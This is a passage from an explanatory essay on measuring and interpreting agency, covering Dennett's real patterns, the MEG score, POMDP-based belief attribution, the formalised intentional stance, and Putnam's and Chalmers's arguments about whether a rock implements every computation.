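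Dennett explains what makes a pattern real using black-and-white images of 900 dots, which show five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message could describe the bars and list the exceptions. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can produce that description.

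Two of his images have 25% noise. If that means that a quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, listing the 225 exceptions at about 10 bits each would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 bits needed to send every dot. But an efficient code that uses the 25% error rate can record the exceptions in about 730 bits. The bars are then a real pattern if describing them and the code takes fewer than the remaining 170 bits. If half the dots were wrong, such a code would save nothing.

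People see the bars immediately in most of the images. If the same data were written as a string of digits and letters, few people would notice any pattern. Dennett says that creatures with different senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss. In his view, observers differ in the patterns they can detect and use, but the patterns exist whether or not anyone detects them. He calls this "mild realism" and distinguishes it from the view he attributes to Richard Rorty, that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.

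MEG fits this account well because it measures compression. Suppose the corridor mouse goes to the cheese on 80% of 1,000 trials, and we know where the cheese was each time. Recording the moves one by one takes 1,000 bits, but a code based on the cheese goal takes about 722. The 278 bits saved are the mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats per trial, converted to bits and added up over the 1,000 trials. By Dennett's criterion, the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese is a real pattern if describing the goal takes fewer than 278 bits. A researcher who uses only final position as the target gets a score of 0 and misses the pattern.

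However, a real pattern need not be a goal. A mouse that always turns left from habit has a more compressible record than the cheese-seeker. The cheese-seeker's record is just as compressible under the rule "go to the side where the cheese is, 80% of the time", which doesn't refer to wanting anything. Dennett's criterion therefore better supports the claim that the score is objective than the claim that it measures agency. The philosopher McAllister notes that data contain many patterns, which raises the question of how to tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon.

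Dennett rules out one trivial way of finding a pattern in an image, which is to give the image a short name such as "F". A system with a name for every possible 900-dot image needs names up to 900 bits long, so it saves no space. Similarly, the mixture that included a goal for every possible path predicted no better than a uniform guess.

### The comparison with velocity

Velocity is relative to a frame of reference but objective once the frame is given. If a mouse walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 20 metres per second, its velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 21 relative to the track. Both figures are equally correct, and instruments can confirm them. Similarly, once a modeller has fixed the variables, actions and target, anyone who calculates MEG correctly for the 80% mouse will get 0.19.

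The comparison with velocity fails when we try to convert between frames. A passenger can convert the mouse's velocity to the track's frame by adding 20. No known rule converts agency scores between frames in general, and for some changes of frame no such rule can exist. For example, a mouse that always goes left and a mouse that moves at random both score 0 when the target is getting the cheese, but they score 0.69 and 0 when the target is final position. A conversion rule would have to turn the same 0 into two different numbers, so we have to calculate the new score from the mouse's policy instead.

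The effects of a few modelling changes follow simple rules. For example, MEG stays the same if the modeller doubles the utilities or splits every action into two that are equivalent for the goal.

Physicists also have a precise definition of the frames they treat as equivalent, and they can identify quantities that are the same in all those frames, such as the speed of light in a vacuum. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such a definition for agency, but a few results about agency are similar, within limits. A mouse that chooses evenly between two moves, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for every target as long as the modeller keeps the same two moves. But its score can change if the modeller divides the moves differently.

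### Finding every permitted interpretation

Another approach replaces the score with the set of all interpretations that a system allows. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives conditions for interpreting a system's internal states as beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends this to goals and actions.

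A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state directly. It specifies how actions change the hidden state, which inputs the agent receives and what rewards it earns. To interpret a system, the modeller chooses a POMDP and assigns a belief to each of the system's internal states. A belief here is a probability for each hidden state. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

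- When an input changes the internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- The system's output must be the best action for its current belief.

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of this kind. In their example, based on a problem by Sondik with two hidden states, the machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 if m is below about 0.12, and action 2 otherwise.

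Suppose m is 0.05, so the machine takes action 1, and it then receives input 1. Its rule changes m to 15/(6 × 0.05 + 20) − ½ = 0.24. We can check this against Bayes' rule. Action 1 leads to hidden state 1 with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, so the probability of state 1 after the action is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.485. Input 1 has probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, so the updated probability is

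(0.485 × 0.2) / (0.485 × 0.2 + 0.515 × 0.6) = 0.24

The two results agree. If the modeller had interpreted m as the probability of hidden state 2 in the same problem, Bayes' rule would have given 0.92 instead of 0.24, so that interpretation would fail. The system's dynamics therefore limit what the modeller can attribute to it. The POMDP doesn't have to match the system's real surroundings, because Biehl and Virgo only require beliefs to be consistent.

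McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret a system using only its outward behaviour. They pair the system with an imagined environment, which supplies the system's inputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't observe. This interpretation is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success. Their results, proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), show that this test is very permissive.

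Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible, every policy is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the missing cheese does apply to this case. For every deterministic policy, there is also an environment in which it is the only optimal policy, such as one where any departure from it permanently rules out success. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because the deterministic policies it mixes would do equally well. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because we can't pick out agents just by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

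The same behaviour can also fit different beliefs. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of winning a prize but isn't told the result. Winners then go to room X and losers to room Y, and the rooms look identical. Lever A wins another prize in X, and lever B wins a prize in Y. A player who only wants to win at least once should pull B, which raises the chance from 90% to 100%. We could say that this player acts as if certain of being in Y, or that the player thinks X is 90% likely but doesn't care about a second prize. McGregor and colleagues show that both kinds of interpretation are permissible. They use "value-laden filtering" to mean updating beliefs as if success has not yet occurred.

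The set of permissible interpretations doesn't depend on a prior, so observers who agree on the inputs, outputs, time steps and definition of success should agree on the set. But the set may not be very informative, because it includes so many interpretations. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which are better. Ranking the interpretations by simplicity would bring back the dependence on a language or a prior.

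They suspect that the answer may involve limits on a system's memory or other abilities. Suppose a mouse with no memory comes to two identical doors in turn, with cheese behind only the second. Its trip ends when it enters a door or has passed both. If it always enters or never enters, it never gets the cheese. If it enters each door it reaches with probability ½, it gets the cheese ½ × ½ = 25% of the time, more often than with any other probability. Its random behaviour is therefore uniquely optimal given its lack of memory, although a mouse with memory could get the cheese every time.

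### Does a rock implement every computation?

If nearly anything can be interpreted, perhaps we learn nothing about a system by interpreting it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly about computation in 1988, claiming that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules.

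Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its successive states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we label r₁ and r₃ as A, and r₂ and r₄ as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. Different labels would give A, A, B, B. If implementing a program requires only that such a labelling exists, the program an object runs depends entirely on the observer's labels.

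In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than matching one sequence of events. The object must also be disposed to make the right transitions from states it never enters and in response to inputs it never receives. Chalmers found this condition too weak for automata without inputs, because an object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could implement any of them. He therefore also required the separate parts of a computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, with the right causal connections between them. A rock is very unlikely to meet these conditions for a complex computation.

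The requirement about inputs also matters for agency. Suppose a rock lies in the corridor for ten trials, and an interpreter labels its physical state in each trial "left" or "right" to match the cheese. The labelled record looks like that of an agent that always goes to the cheese. But if the cheese had been on the other side in the fourth trial, the rock would have been in almost the same state, so the label would have been wrong.

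Biehl and Virgo's conditions lead to a similar result. If the rock's next state is the same whatever input it receives, its next belief must also be the same after every input that the interpretation allows. We therefore can't interpret the rock as learning anything from its inputs.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a simplicity test, under which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can interpret the system as having that pattern. Interpreting the rock as carrying out an irregular computation with two states and 1,000 steps would generally take about 1,000 bits, because the program has to list the label for each step. If a lamp really carries out the computation, the program only has to include the rule "on means A, off means B", however long the lamp runs.

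These replies limit how we can interpret a system's physical states, but they still allow trivial goals. The rock stays where it is whatever happens to the cheese, so its behaviour is optimal in an imagined environment where moving would rule out success. That interpretation is short, covers every input and describes the rock's real behaviour. We can reject it because "the rock stays where it is" is shorter and predicts the same behaviour.
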